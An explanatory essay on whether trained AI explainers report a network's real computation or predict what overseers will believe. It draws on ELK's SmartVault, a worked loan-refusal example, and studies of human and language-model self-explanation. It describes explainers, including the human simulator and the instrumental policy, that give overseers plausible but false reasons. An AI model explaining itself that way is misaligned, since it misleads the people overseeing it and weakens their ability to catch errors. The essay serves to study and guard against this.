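# Explanations That Predict the Overseer Instead of Reporting the Computation

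## What is the difference between reporting a computation and predicting what the overseer will believe?

A neural network computes its output through a very large number of small arithmetic steps. The people who rely on it usually see only the input and the output, so they need an explanation to know why it gave a particular output. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, studies three common kinds: highlighted words in the input, a free-text rationale, and a chain of reasoning that a language model writes before it answers. Developers can train a model to give explanations much as they train it to give good answers. People, or AI graders standing in for them, score the explanations, and training makes the model more likely to give explanations like those that scored well. The graders judge whether an explanation sounds right without seeing the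 arithmetic. It may sound right because it names what produced the output or because it names what the graders would have guessed anyway.

Scoring outputs alone would be simpler than also supervising reasons, but a right output can come from a wrong reason, and the difference may show only on inputs that nobody tried during training. The Astral Codex Ten post *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) describes an imaginary robot that is rewarded whenever it puts a strawberry in a bucket. During training, strawberries are the only red things nearby and the glint of the metal bucket is the brightest light, so the robot may have learned to throw red things at light sources. This puts every strawberry in the bucket, but on a street at night the same robot might pull off somebody's red nose and throw it at a lamp.

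EleutherAI, a research group, published a milder case with real language models in December 2023. The team trained models to answer as accurately as they could when a question followed the name "Alice", and to use an unreliable rule of thumb when it followed "Bob". When the rule happens to give the right answer, Alice and Bob agree, so grading those answers can't reveal which method produced them. Training on outputs alone can therefore strengthen behaviour that looks good but comes from a bad process. This risk also motivates *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025).

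The *main model* is the network whose outputs need explaining. The *explainer* answers questions about the main model, including why it gave an output. It can be a separate network or an extra part of the same one. The *overseer* is the person or AI grader whose judgments are used to train or check the explanations. Between input and output, the main model computes many intermediate numbers, called *activations*. Any reason for an output lies in those activations and the fixed weights that combine them.

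An explanation is *faithful* if it names what produced the output, and *plausible* if the overseer finds it convincing. Many explanations are both. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) criticized researchers for repeatedly conflating the two. One of their examples is a separate component that learns from human-supplied explanations to write a textual explanation of a model's decision. Such a component will be good at plausibility, they wrote, but has no guarantee of faithfulness. They also imagined a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's real reasoning. A convincing but false explanation could be the worst outcome in that case, worse than one the judge would have rejected.

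### The SmartVault

A story about guarding a diamond helps show what an explainer might be doing, although nobody in the story asks for reasons. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK; Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and moving parts that an AI system operates to keep a diamond safe. The main model is a predictor. It takes the camera footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and outputs a prediction of the footage the camera will show if the vault carries out those actions. People rate predicted footage as good or bad, another model learns to imitate their ratings, and a search procedure looks for the actions whose predicted footage gets the best rating.

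Many of the candidate plans are far too complicated for a person to follow, so people judge them by the footage. A plan that ends with the diamond on its pedestal gets the same rating as one that ends with a picture of the diamond in front of the lens, so the search doesn't favor the plan that leaves the diamond in place.

Christiano and colleagues propose asking the network what happened. If the predictor correctly forecasts that the camera will still show a diamond after a robber has tampered with the camera, its computation must take the tampering into account, since otherwise the forecast would have been wrong. They therefore add a second output, or "head", which shares the predictor's computation of what is going on and answers questions in words. They call this head the reporter; it is the explainer in the terms above. People train it on situations simple enough that they are sure what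 happened, and hope that it will keep answering truthfully in situations they can't follow.

To work out what such a head could learn, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor works by inference in a Bayes net, a network of variables with arrows showing which depends on which and probabilities attached to the dependencies. They suppose the overseer has a Bayes net too, with different variables. They admit that real networks are messier, but doubt that this would make a truthful explainer any easier to get.

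Now a robber comes in, puts a screen showing the diamond on its pedestal in front of the camera, and leaves with the real diamond. The predictor receives the first part of the footage and the vault's planned actions. From these it infers values for its other variables, including those that represent a screen close to the lens and a diamond leaving the building. It uses those values to compute the second part of the footage, which shows the diamond still on its pedestal. Someone then asks the explainer, "Is the diamond in the room?"

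One kind of explainer, the *direct translator*, reads the main model's internal state and translates it into human terms. Suppose the predictor has a variable for every point in space, recording what occupies that point. The overseer thinks of the diamond's location as a single variable, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The direct translator searches the points for the diamond, matches its position to "inside a robber's pack", and answers "No" without needing the predicted footage.

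The *human simulator* works out what the overseer would believe from what the overseer can see, and gives that as its answer. It takes the first part of the footage, the planned actions and the predicted second part of the footage from the predictor, then reasons from them as the overseer would. The diamond is on the pedestal before and after, and nothing in between looks odd. A person watching would conclude that the diamond is inside the SmartVault, so the human simulator answers "Yes". The name also applies when the overseer is an AI grader instead of a person.

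Let $z$ be the main model's activations and $o(z)$ the part of their information that the overseer also sees. Let $t$ be a correct translation from the main model's variables into the overseer's, and let $h$ be the function from what the overseer sees to what the overseer concludes. The direct translator computes $t(z)$, and the human simulator computes $h(o(z))$. Both take $z$ as input, so giving an explainer access to the main model's activations does not by itself determine which function it will compute.

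They also agree a good deal of the time:

| What happens in the vault | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody comes in | The diamond | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A robber takes the diamond in plain view | An empty pedestal | "No" | "No" |
| A robber puts up a screen, and its edge shows | The diamond, with the edge of a screen | "No" | "No" |
| A robber puts up a screen that nobody could spot | The diamond | "No" | "Yes" |

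The direct translator and the human simulator give different answers only in the case of the hidden theft. An overseer labeling that footage would write "Yes", as the human simulator does, which is one reason training might produce the human simulator. The direct translator reports what the main model computed, so it too will give a wrong answer if the robber's trick is good enough to mislead that model.

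The problem with the human simulator is that its answers depend only on what the overseer could already see. An overseer who consults it gets back a conclusion they would have reached alone, but the conclusion seems more authoritative because it comes from a system with access to the inside of the predictor. None of this requires an intention to deceive. This is a problem even when the answers are true. In ordinary conditions the simulator is as reliable as the overseer, and a more attentive overseer with better cameras would make it more reliable.

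Christiano and colleagues study such failures on paper, in a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a way of training the explainer. The breaker replies with a test case, which describes how the main model and the overseer might each work inside. The builder says what a good explainer would do in that case, and the breaker describes a bad explainer that the training could produce instead, one that does just as well on the training data but gives a plainly wrong answer somewhere else. The builder may object that the case makes no sense, or that the training would find the good explainer after all. If the objection fails, the case is a *counterexample* and the builder needs a new proposal. The breaker's case only has to be possible, not likely, because the goal is a method that works whatever the main model has learned. Christiano and colleagues fear that a method that relies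 on people outsmarting AI systems could stop working soon after people no longer can, with little warning. The breaker must stick to clear failures, where the question is simple, the answer is definitely wrong and the main model's computation contained the right one. In the opening round, the SmartVault example, the method is to train on easy questions, the test case is the pair of Bayes nets, and the bad explainer is the human simulator.

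### From the diamond to the refused loan

Christiano and colleagues chose the question of whether a diamond is in a room partly because they wanted questions about objective properties of the outside world. They set aside "claims about what the AI is 'trying' to do". An explanation of an output answers a different sort of question. Suppose a bank uses a neural network to decide on loan applications, and an explainer attached to the network has to answer "Why did you refuse this loan?"

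Suppose a network refuses a loan application that lists the applicant's salary, existing debts, one missed card payment and postcode. The postcode tipped the decision, and the missed payment made no difference. The overseer, an experienced loan officer, sees the form and the refusal. A direct translator works out from the network's activations what the refusal depended on, and answers that it was the postcode. A human simulator works out what a loan officer would conclude from the form and the refusal, and answers that it was the missed payment, as the officer had also concluded. The applicant then pays every bill on time for a year and applies again, but the network refuses again because the postcode is the same.

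The form and the decision correspond to the SmartVault's footage, and what the network's output really depended on corresponds to the diamond's real location. If a missed payment really did cause an applicant's rejection, both explainers would give the same true answer. Christiano had written about this worry before the SmartVault, as the problem of "informed oversight": how to give sensible rewards to an agent when the overseer may not know what the agent knows about its own action. Arbital's *Informed oversight* points out that this can be hard even for an overseer smarter than the agent. Saunders, in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, discusses Christiano's idea of rewarding the agent for an informative explanation as well as for the action, and notes that the agent does better to withhold a good explanation when it would lower the overseer's opinion of the action.

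The predictor has to track the diamond, or something equivalent, to get the footage right, so the direct translator has something to look up. But nothing similar forces the loan network to record its own reasons. It can compute a refusal without representing anywhere that the postcode was decisive. A faithful explainer for reasons may therefore have to do more than translate, and find out which activations would have changed the output if they had been different. A large language model might have some usable representation of why it does what it does, but the argument that guarantees one for the diamond doesn't apply here.

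The word "why" is also ambiguous. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, the Alignment Research Center's follow-up to the ELK report, distinguishes teleological explanations from mechanistic ones. If someone asks why a network refuses loans like this, one true teleological answer is that training fitted it to the bank's past decisions. That answer would be the same for every applicant. Faithfulness concerns mechanistic explanations, which take the trained weights as given and account for the output in terms of those weights and the input.

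The same follow-up changes the SmartVault question from whether the diamond is in the room to whether it appears on camera for the normal reason, the one that held in all the cases people have checked. Similar questions arise with language models. When a model writes a story in which a character gets a factual question wrong, the model may not have the answer, or it may have the answer and represent the character as someone who doesn't. When a user asks whether at least one of two statements is true, the model might reply "yes" because of either one. In each example, the text is the same whichever mechanism produced it. The Center wants to tell such mechanisms apart, but it admits that it doesn't yet have an adequate definition of an explanation.

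Jacovi and Goldberg point out that an explanation short enough to read only approximates what the network did, so it loses information and will be inaccurate for some inputs. They conclude that faithfulness should be measured in degrees and that a perfectly faithful explanation is probably unattainable. This weakens the builder and breaker game somewhat, because the game depends on answers being clearly right or clearly wrong. Even the answer "the postcode" simplifies what the loan network did with several numbers at once.

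Still, some answers about reasons are plainly wrong, and Christiano and colleagues give an example in an appendix. A man says "Paris" when someone asks him for the capital of France. The natural explanation is that he learned it at school. Suppose, though, that a tiny machine has replaced the part of his brain that recalls facts, and that the machine computes the answer and controls his neurons so that he says it. Then "he learned it at school" is false, even though it would sound reasonable to an observer and is what a human simulator would say. Likewise, we don't need a detailed theory of explanation to see that if the missed payment in the loan example had no effect on the decision, an explanation that cites it is wrong.

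For training, the most important change is in the labels, the correct answers from which an explainer learns. Someone who doubts the explainer about the diamond can sometimes go and look, though this can fail. Christiano and colleagues discuss sending a person into the vault to write a report, and worry that the vault might incapacitate the visitor and write the report itself. But looking works in easy cases, and a person can even stage a theft and label it correctly because they know what they did. The overseer of the loan network can't check an explanation this way. They can inspect the network's activations, but these are columns of numbers, and an overseer who could read the cause of a refusal from them would not need an explainer.

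Jacovi and Goldberg make that argument more generally. They say people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because if they understood the model they wouldn't need the explanation, and that for similar reasons nobody can supply labels of faithfulness to train on. Taken literally, this seems a little too strong. EleutherAI's researchers know a lot about why their models answer as they do after the name "Bob", because the researchers trained the rule of thumb into them. A bank can also run an application through its network again with a different postcode and see whether the refusal becomes an approval. Both are experiments on the main model, and they take more work than reading an explanation. There is also no obvious way to score the results, since according to *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) researchers have no agreed metric for faithfulness. But Jacovi and Goldberg's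 point does hold for someone who has seen only the application, the decision and the explanation, because that person cannot supply the label. If a bank has its loan officers grade ten thousand explanations that way, the grades will record what the officers find convincing.

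## Why would training produce an explainer that predicts the overseer?

Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, adjusts a network's weights in small steps to make answers with good grades more likely. The loan officers grade the answer, not how the explainer produced it, so their grades can distinguish a faithful explainer from a human simulator only on applications where the two give different answers.

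### A thousand refused loans

Suppose the bank's network refuses 1,000 applications (the numbers are illustrative). In 900 of them, the applicant's debt ratio (the share of income that goes on debt payments) made the difference, and a loan officer reading the form would also name the debt ratio. In the other 100, the postcode made the difference. The officer would accept "postcode" as the explanation in 20 of these, perhaps because the applicant has hardly any debt and nothing else on the form could account for the refusal. In the other 80, the debt ratio is a bit high, so the officer would accept "debt ratio" and reject "postcode".

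Suppose the officer rates every explanation. A faithful explainer answers "debt ratio" 900 times and "postcode" 100 times, and the officer accepts all 900 of the first and 20 of the second, for a score of 920. A human simulator gives the officer's own conclusion every time and scores 1,000. The faithful explainer loses marks only on the 80 refusals whose explanation the officer would not have guessed, which are the cases for which a bank would want an explainer.

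| Explainer | Answers the officer accepts, out of 1,000 | True answers, out of 1,000 | Right answers on the 920 vetted cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful explainer | 920 | 1,000 | 920 |
| Human simulator | 1,000 | 920 | 920 |
| Answers "debt ratio" every time | 980 | 900 | 900 |

The bottom row shows that an explainer that uses neither the form nor the network gets better ratings than the faithful one.

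The last column comes from a more careful bank. This bank puts every application through the network again with a different postcode and a different debt ratio, and sees which change turns the refusal into an approval. It then trains only on the 920 cases in which the reason the officer accepts is also the true one. The faithful explainer and the human simulator both get all 920 right, so the data cannot separate them. (The bank could instead keep the other 80 and label them with the reason it measured. That would be a different training method, because the officer's opinion would no longer set the score.)

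Developers can add a regularizer to the training loss, a term that penalizes some property of the explainer other than wrong answers. Let $e$ be the share of training cases in which an explainer's answer counts as wrong, $R$ its score on the penalized property, and $\lambda > 0$ the weight of the penalty. Training looks for an explainer with a low value of

$$L = e + \lambda R.$$

Write $F$ for the faithful explainer and $S$ for the human simulator. The faithful explainer has the lower loss when

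$$\lambda\,(R_S - R_F) > e_F - e_S.$$

On the vetted cases the right-hand side is zero, so training favors the explainer with the lower $R$, however small the difference. When the officer rates everything, $e_F = 0.08$ and $e_S = 0$, so training favors the faithful explainer only if the difference in penalties, weighted by $\lambda$, exceeds 0.08. With $\lambda = 0.1$, for example, the human simulator's $R$ must be more than 0.8 higher than the faithful explainer's.

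Christiano and colleagues discuss regularizers for the tied case. They assume labels without errors, so training selects the explainer with the lower penalty, and they look for a penalty that would be hard for the human simulator to avoid. Complexity is an obvious candidate for $R$, but with the officer's ratings, no positive $\lambda$ would make training select the faithful explainer, because the explainer that always answers "debt ratio" is both simpler and better rated. On the vetted cases, the constant answer is wrong 20 times in 920, an error rate of about 0.022, so training with a modest complexity penalty would not select it.

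Without a regularizer, something else has to break the tie between explainers that fit the data equally well. Gradient descent tends to find some of these functions more readily than others, which researchers call its inductive bias. Christiano and colleagues think it isn't obvious which explainer gradient descent would find. Astral Codex Ten describes the AI as choosing for "inscrutable AI reasons", or by a coin flip.

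The vetted data leave open every possible way of answering the 80 missing cases. Even with only two reasons to choose from, that makes $2^{80}$ combinations. Nearly all of these would be bizarre functions that give little cause for worry. The ELK report sets aside, for instance, an explainer that answers correctly except in the year 2022, when it answers "banana", because ordinary regularization would probably get rid of it. The human simulator is harder to dismiss because it applies one coherent rule to every application, which is to answer as a loan officer would conclude.

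A perfect record on vetted data also doesn't limit how many false reasons an explainer can give later. Suppose the bank expands into a city where the postcode causes 500 of every 1,000 refusals, and its officers still spot only one in five of those cases. The human simulator will then give false reasons for 400 of every 1,000 refusals.

### Errors in the labels

The human simulator and the direct translator have the same loss when the labels are right. If the overseer makes a systematic error, the human simulator reproduces it and the direct translator doesn't, so Christiano and colleagues conclude that any such error gives the human simulator a lower loss. For example, an explainer can learn that an officer habitually and wrongly blames the debt ratio. If the officer instead ticks the wrong box at random, neither explainer can predict the error, and both lose the same amount on average.

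Selecting cases by the overseer's confidence is less reliable than vetting them, because it keeps the mistakes the overseer feels sure about. Say the officer feels sure about all 920 vetted cases and also about 50 of the other 80, which the officer got wrong. A bank that trains on every case the officer feels sure about drops 30 mistakes but keeps 50, so the faithful explainer is marked wrong on 50 of 970 cases, an error rate of about 0.052. The opening method in the ELK report also selects its training questions by confidence. This is safer with simple break-ins, because people who watch one on camera are usually right to feel sure, whereas a loan officer's certainty about the inside of a neural network deserves less trust.

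In *Teaching ML to Answer Questions Honestly Instead of Predicting Human Answers* (2021), Christiano wrote that even a small advantage from wrong labels will eventually dominate in a large enough dataset, whichever explainer was more probable to begin with. Suppose each extra bit needed to specify an explainer halves its probability before training. That reduction applies only once, but an explainer is penalized every time it disagrees with a label. Suppose also that the faithful explainer starts with a 9,000-bit advantage over the human simulator, and each mistaken label reduces that advantage by one bit. If 8 in every 100 labels are mistaken, the advantage is gone after 112,500 labels. If one in 10,000 is mistaken, it lasts for 90 million. In terms of the loss above, $\lambda$ shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ as the number of labels $n$ grows. Developers can hold $\lambda$ fixed instead,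 but then the penalty can also outweigh a large number of correct labels.

Christiano and colleagues are fairly relaxed about errors in the labels. They argue that if a training method would find the faithful explainer on perfect data, it would also find it with some small enough amount of error. They call this amount the "margin of error", and in the formula it is $\lambda\,(R_S - R_F)$. If 10,000 examples are enough to train the explainer, any error rate well below one in 10,000 is tolerable. They even think that realistic care might produce a billion labels without a single error. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had described essentially the same failure before them, was more worried about the labels. They read him as having some hope of dealing with errors in contemporary systems but expecting trouble with sufficiently powerful ones. They reply that a naive method could produce the human simulator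 even from perfect data, so it makes sense to ask first what would lead training to one explainer rather than the other.

They also suggest ways to make errors rarer or less harmful. One is to penalize only clear mistakes. For each answer, the developers generate an alternative, and the answer gets a loss of 1 if the overseer finds it unambiguously worse than the alternative and 0 otherwise. If the officer finds "postcode" merely surprising in 70 of the 80 disputed cases and plainly wrong in 10, the gap between the two explainers falls from 0.08 to 0.01. But false answers that only look doubtful also go unpenalized. Another suggestion is to train an AI critic that points out how the overseer might be mistaken. This will often leave the overseer undecided, which does no harm as long as the overseer is still confident and right in enough cases. Developers could also search for the few training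 examples that have an unusually large influence on the explainer's answers in confusing situations, and relabel or discard them.

In *Teaching ML to Answer Questions Honestly*, Christiano aimed only for labels that are not wrong in any way the model can identify. For example, someone counting the chairs in a room might miss one hidden behind something else. If the main model doesn't know about that chair either, the wrong label doesn't push training from the faithful explainer towards the human simulator. This seems to help much less when the question is about reasons. The postcode did change the network's output, so the evidence for it is in the weights and activations, where a good enough explainer could find it. Training therefore penalises such an explainer for answering correctly in each of the 80 cases the officer misjudged.

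Better overseers reduce the number of such cases, but the human simulator still outscores the faithful explainer. Suppose the bank teaches its officers about postcodes, and they accept "postcode" in 60 of the 100 cases instead of 20. The faithful explainer's score rises to 960. The human simulator still scores 1,000, and 960 of its answers are now true because it predicts better-informed officers.

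Christiano and colleagues follow the same pattern through several rounds of their game. In one, a person uses one of a hundred possible software weaknesses to tamper with the SmartVault's camera, then labels the footage knowing which one they used. Someone who only watches the footage might think of three other weaknesses, find no trace of them, and conclude that all is well. An explainer that imitates this observer would now be penalized. One that checks for all hundred weaknesses would avoid the penalty, but it still reasons only with human concepts, so it would miss an attack that relies on physics no person understands.

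So the builder proposes that AI assistants teach people the missing physics. The breaker replies that this could take far more resources than training the main model did. Gradient descent can produce a network that predicts how proteins fold, such as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, but producing one that can also teach people why a given protein folds as it does may take much more work. Christiano describes the general difficulty in *Teaching ML to Answer Questions Honestly*. A model can learn whatever process actually generates the labels, and that process can't produce correct labels for the cases it gets wrong.

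### The intended and the instrumental policy

The same post calls the two explainers the *intended* model and the *instrumental* model. Its example is a model that receives video of the past few days and answers questions about what will happen next, such as whether Alice will take the train home tonight. The intended model has a model of the world and translates it into ordinary language. The instrumental model has a similar model of the world, along with information about how the training answers are produced, and it answers by predicting what that process would produce. Suppose the world model correctly predicts that somebody will blackmail Alice tomorrow, but the people who write the training answers would not notice. When asked, the intended model will mention the blackmail, while the instrumental model will answer as if there were no blackmail.

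Christiano also distinguishes between intended and instrumental policies, where a policy is a rule for choosing outputs. The instrumental policy covers more than a human simulator does. *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* quotes his earlier definition of it, which is to produce the output that will get the lowest loss for any input, and explains this as giving descriptions that merely seem plausible to people. If loan officers happen to give better marks to explanations that contain a percentage, an explainer with this policy will include one, whether or not the officers would have thought of it themselves. The policy adapts to whatever the developers score, so a cleverer scoring rule can change what the explainer writes without making it faithful.

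Training might find the instrumental policy even if every label is correct. A main model that has to predict people already contains machinery for doing so, which the explainer can reuse. In Christiano's made-up figures, the world model takes a trillion bits to specify in either case. The intended way of getting answers out of it takes another 10,000 bits, and the instrumental way takes another 1,000. The difference is less than a hundred-millionth of the total, but if each extra bit halves the odds that training finds a policy, those 9,000 bits make the instrumental policy far more likely.

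The loan network may also have useful machinery of this kind, because it was trained to match past decisions by the bank's loan officers. A language model that explains its own answers has far more of this machinery to reuse, because it learned from human writing, which is full of people giving reasons that others found acceptable.

Christiano later argued, in *Answering Questions Honestly Given World-Model Mismatches*, that copying the human answer might be simpler even if the main model had no other need to predict anyone. Let $\omega$ be the observations and $q$ the question. Someone who reasons perfectly from human beliefs $P$ about the state of the world $s$ would give the answer

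$$A_{\text{human}} = \text{Answer}\big(q,\; P(s \mid \omega)\big).$$

The main model has different beliefs $P'$ about states $s'$, which it describes in its own terms. The intended answer is

$$A_{\text{intended}} = \text{Answer}\big(q,\; c(P'(s' \mid \omega))\big),$$

where $c$ is the correspondence that turns the main model's description of the world into the human one. Computing $A_{\text{human}}$ takes a knowledge of human beliefs and of how the observations depend on the state of the world. Computing $A_{\text{intended}}$ takes $c$, and $c$ may be very complicated. For the loan network, the contrast is between learning ordinary facts about lending and learning which combinations of many thousands of activations amount to "the postcode decided it".

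Christiano called this argument "kind of shaky". He did not think people really reason this way, and he allowed that $c$ might be simple after all. The argument still shows that the failure can arise without any part of the system modeling anyone's reactions.

The terms "instrumental" and "human simulator" can hide that route, since they suggest an explainer that models its overseer and tries to please them. An explainer can give the overseer's answers without doing either. Suppose a network trains on the bank's 920 vetted cases and learns some facts about lending, such as that high debt ratios lead to refusals, and that the postcode is a more likely cause when debts are small and payments punctual. This network contains no representation of a loan officer, yet it gives an officer's answers, including the 80 wrong ones on the refusals that the bank left out. It gets those wrong because it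 reasons about the application on its own instead of reading the main model. A stronger motive to be honest wouldn't help, because the network has no true answer to withhold. It would have to get its answers from the main model.

This innocent account fits the vetted data best, because an explainer trained on correct labels gains nothing by also predicting what people would think. When the labels contain the officers' habitual mistakes, an explainer that models the officers will outscore one that only reasons about lending. In either case, an explainer can reach its score without any intention to deceive.

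### Why the faithful explainer might win anyway

Christiano and colleagues take seriously the possibility that training would instead produce an explainer that reports the main model's computation. The main model already needs an understanding of what is going on to make its predictions, and they find it plausible, at first sight, that translating this understanding into words is the most natural way to answer questions. An explainer that learned to do this on easy questions would keep doing it on hard ones. They think many people who are optimistic about AI safety in practice rely on something like this, at least implicitly.

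A version of the argument works for the loan network. Suppose the network's last step adds a contribution from the debt ratio to one from the postcode, and refuses the loan if the total is too high. An explainer with access to the activations can compare the two contributions and name the larger. That one rule gets all 920 vetted cases right, including the 20 where the answer is "postcode". To match it, a human simulator would have to learn what makes loan officers blame the debt ratio and, from 20 examples, what makes them suspect a postcode. The comparison looks easier to learn, and it gives the true answer in the 80 cases the bank left out.

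If gradient descent does favor the intended explainer, training would also tolerate some bad labels. Christiano and colleagues say this inductive bias would put them in a "really good place", because only a very small fraction of the training data would then support the human simulator, and developers could look for that fraction and remove it.

Which explainer training produces depends heavily on how the network arranges its computation. If the postcode affects the decision only in combination with income, age and loan size, and that effect is spread over thousands of activations, the explainer can't find the reason by comparing two numbers. It has to do a long calculation, while the facts about lending that a human simulator needs stay as simple as before. The optimistic argument also assumes that the network already has the representation the explainer needs. The loan network, unlike the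 SmartVault's predictor, may not have it. Experiments on real networks can test how far training on easy cases carries over to hard ones.

The argument also doesn't apply to the bank whose officers rate every answer, because there the two explainers don't score equally. Even if the bank began with a perfectly faithful explainer, the officers would reject 80 of every thousand answers it gave, and each further round of training would make those rejected answers less likely.

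## How can one tell which kind of explanation a model gives, and what have tests found?

A false explanation doesn't by itself show that a model is predicting its overseer. The explanation might be wrong in a way no reader would have expected, or it might match a reader's expectations for reasons unrelated to approval. So it helps to distinguish three claims: that explanations are often unfaithful, that they err towards what a reader expects, and that training on approval makes them err that way.

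If the bank reran the 1,000 refused loans with one entry changed, it would find that the human simulator gives 80 false reasons, all of which match the loan officer's. An erratic explainer could also give 80 false reasons if it blamed the postcode for 80 refusals that were plainly about debt and got everything else right, but it would agree with the officer only 840 times. The two explainers are equally unfaithful, but only the human simulator's errors match what the officer expects.

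To show that training on the officers' grades caused the errors, the bank would have to test the same explainer before and after that training. Ideally, it would also test a copy given the same amount of training on something else. The bank can't tell where the errors came from by counting false reasons or measuring agreement with the officer.

A useful test is whether the explanation contains anything that someone without access to the computation could not have said. Accuracy alone is not enough to show this. If an explainer gives the true reason in 920 of 1,000 cases, but a loan officer who reads only the form does too, the explainer may also have relied only on the form. The comparison requires an outsider who guesses well, because an explainer that knows more about lending than the officers could beat them by reasoning better about the form, without reading anything from the network.

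### People's reasons and outsiders' guesses

Psychologists first applied this test to people. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) proposed that people usually explain their own behavior by judging which causes would be plausible, rather than by remembering how they came to it. They make these judgments using theories that they mostly share with everyone around them. A man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there may only have asked himself why people enjoy parties, and then checked that the guests weren't people he strongly disliked.

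In one of the experiments they report, by Nisbett and Bellows, women read a long file on a woman applying for a job as a counselor at a crisis center. The experimenters independently varied five factors: whether the file described the applicant as physically attractive, gave her superb academic credentials, had her spill coffee over the interviewer's desk, or mentioned a serious car accident, and whether readers were told they would meet her or somebody else. The readers then rated how much they liked her and how sympathetic, intelligent and flexible they thought she was, and said how much each factor had influenced each rating.

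The experimenters controlled the factors, so they could measure each one's real effect by comparing average ratings with and without it. They also gave a group of observers only a short description of each factor, without the file, and asked how it would influence their judgment. The table gives the correlations, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relation.

| Rating | Readers' stated reasons and observers' guesses | Readers' stated reasons and real effects |
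|---|---|---|
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

The readers explained their ratings much as the observers would have, whether or not the explanation was right. In the row for intelligence, the observers' guesses matched the real effects at 0.98, slightly better than the readers' own very accurate reports, so the accuracy of those reports isn't good evidence that the readers knew what had swayed them. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a correct report shouldn't count as awareness unless it is more accurate than the guesses of outsiders who have only a general description of the situation.

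The experiment's designers picked the other three ratings because they expected implausible factors to influence them, so the near-zero correlations don't show how often people get their reasons wrong in ordinary life. Each correlation rests on only five factors, and a group average can hide an individual who did know what influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson also grant that people might do better if coached or interrupted mid-thought. Still, the results support the claim that explanations err towards what an outsider expects, at least for people in situations like these. They don't show how training affects explanations, since nobody was grading the ones the readers gave.

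### What language models say about their own answers

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a 2025 study by Anthropic, found a similar mismatch in arithmetic. The researchers built a more readable approximation of the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku and used it to trace how the model adds 36 and 59. One path approximated the sum. Another worked out only the last digit, using something like a memorized table in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together the two paths produced 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described adding the 6 and the 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

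That explanation is unfaithful, and anyone who learned addition at school could have given it without seeing the network. The study therefore supports the claims that explanations can be unfaithful and that they err towards what readers expect, although it covers only one kind of problem in one model and relies on an approximation that could miss part of the computation. It does not support the claim about approval. The researchers observed that the model learns to explain by imitating explanations in its training data, but learns to add by a separate process. Human writing contains many descriptions of carrying the 1, so a model could learn this answer without anyone grading its explanations.

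Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that the mismatch between a model's explanation and its computation is unavoidable. A model asked to explain an answer runs again and predicts more text. If it can't consult the weights and activations that produced the answer, its explanation can't be grounded in them, however confident it sounds. Sarkar suggests calling these explanations "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they claim to describe.

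The argument's weak point is its "if" clause. Current language models store intermediate results for the text so far and use them to produce each new word, so some trace of the computation behind an answer is available when the model explains it. The same weights also produce both the answer and the explanation. Sarkar is right that none of this guarantees a faithful explanation, but one can measure whether explanations carry information from the model's internal computation.

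Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tried to measure it with *simulatability*, the degree to which an explanation helps someone predict what a model will do on other inputs. They gave a model a short description of, say, a patient, and had it predict whether the patient had heart disease and explain why. They then picked a similar patient from the same dataset, with at most two features different in most of the datasets. A second model, the predictor, had to guess what the first would answer about the new patient, once without the explanation and once with it. If $a_0$ is the predictor's accuracy without explanations and $a_1$ its accuracy with them, their measure is

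$$\text{NSG} = \frac{a_1 - a_0}{1 - a_0}.$$

Normalized simulatability gain (NSG) is the share of a predictor's missing accuracy that it gains from a model's explanations. A predictor that improves from 70% to 80% has gained 10 of the 30 points it was missing, so the NSG is one third. Across 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, and 7,000 pairs of questions, every model's explanations helped on average, with scores from 11% to 36.5%.

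An explanation can help the predictor even if the model that wrote it has no access to its own computation, just as the observers made good guesses about intelligence without such access. So Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. They used the top three models from each family.

| Family | NSG with the model's own explanation | NSG with another model's explanation | Difference, in percentage points |
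|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

The differences don't always match the rounded percentages exactly. A model's own explanation was more useful in every family, and the differences are too large to be due to chance. In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would quit. GPT-5.2 mainly cited her short service, while Sonnet cited several factors, including education and salary. When the employee had more education and longer service, the two models gave different answers. All five predictors predicted the model's answer correctly with its own explanation and incorrectly with the other model's.

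Mayne and colleagues take the differences as evidence of privileged self-knowledge. But the table also implies that explanations from outside models gave about nine tenths of the benefit. Some of that benefit probably arose because the predictors, without an explanation, expected the answer to change far too often. Reading an explanation roughly halved that error for most predictors, and another model's explanation might do much the same.

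Those nine tenths may reflect more than guesswork. The outside models were explaining their own answers, and if two models weigh the evidence in similar ways, a faithful explanation of one will also fit the other. But the remaining tenth doesn't prove access to the computation. A model that believes education matters a great deal for income may give answers that depend on education, and may also draw on that general belief when asked for its reasons. A loan officer's general beliefs about borrowers could likewise help her predict her own decisions better than a colleague can. The reasoning models might also have drawn on the reasoning they wrote out before answering, though the Gemma models write none and still had a small advantage.

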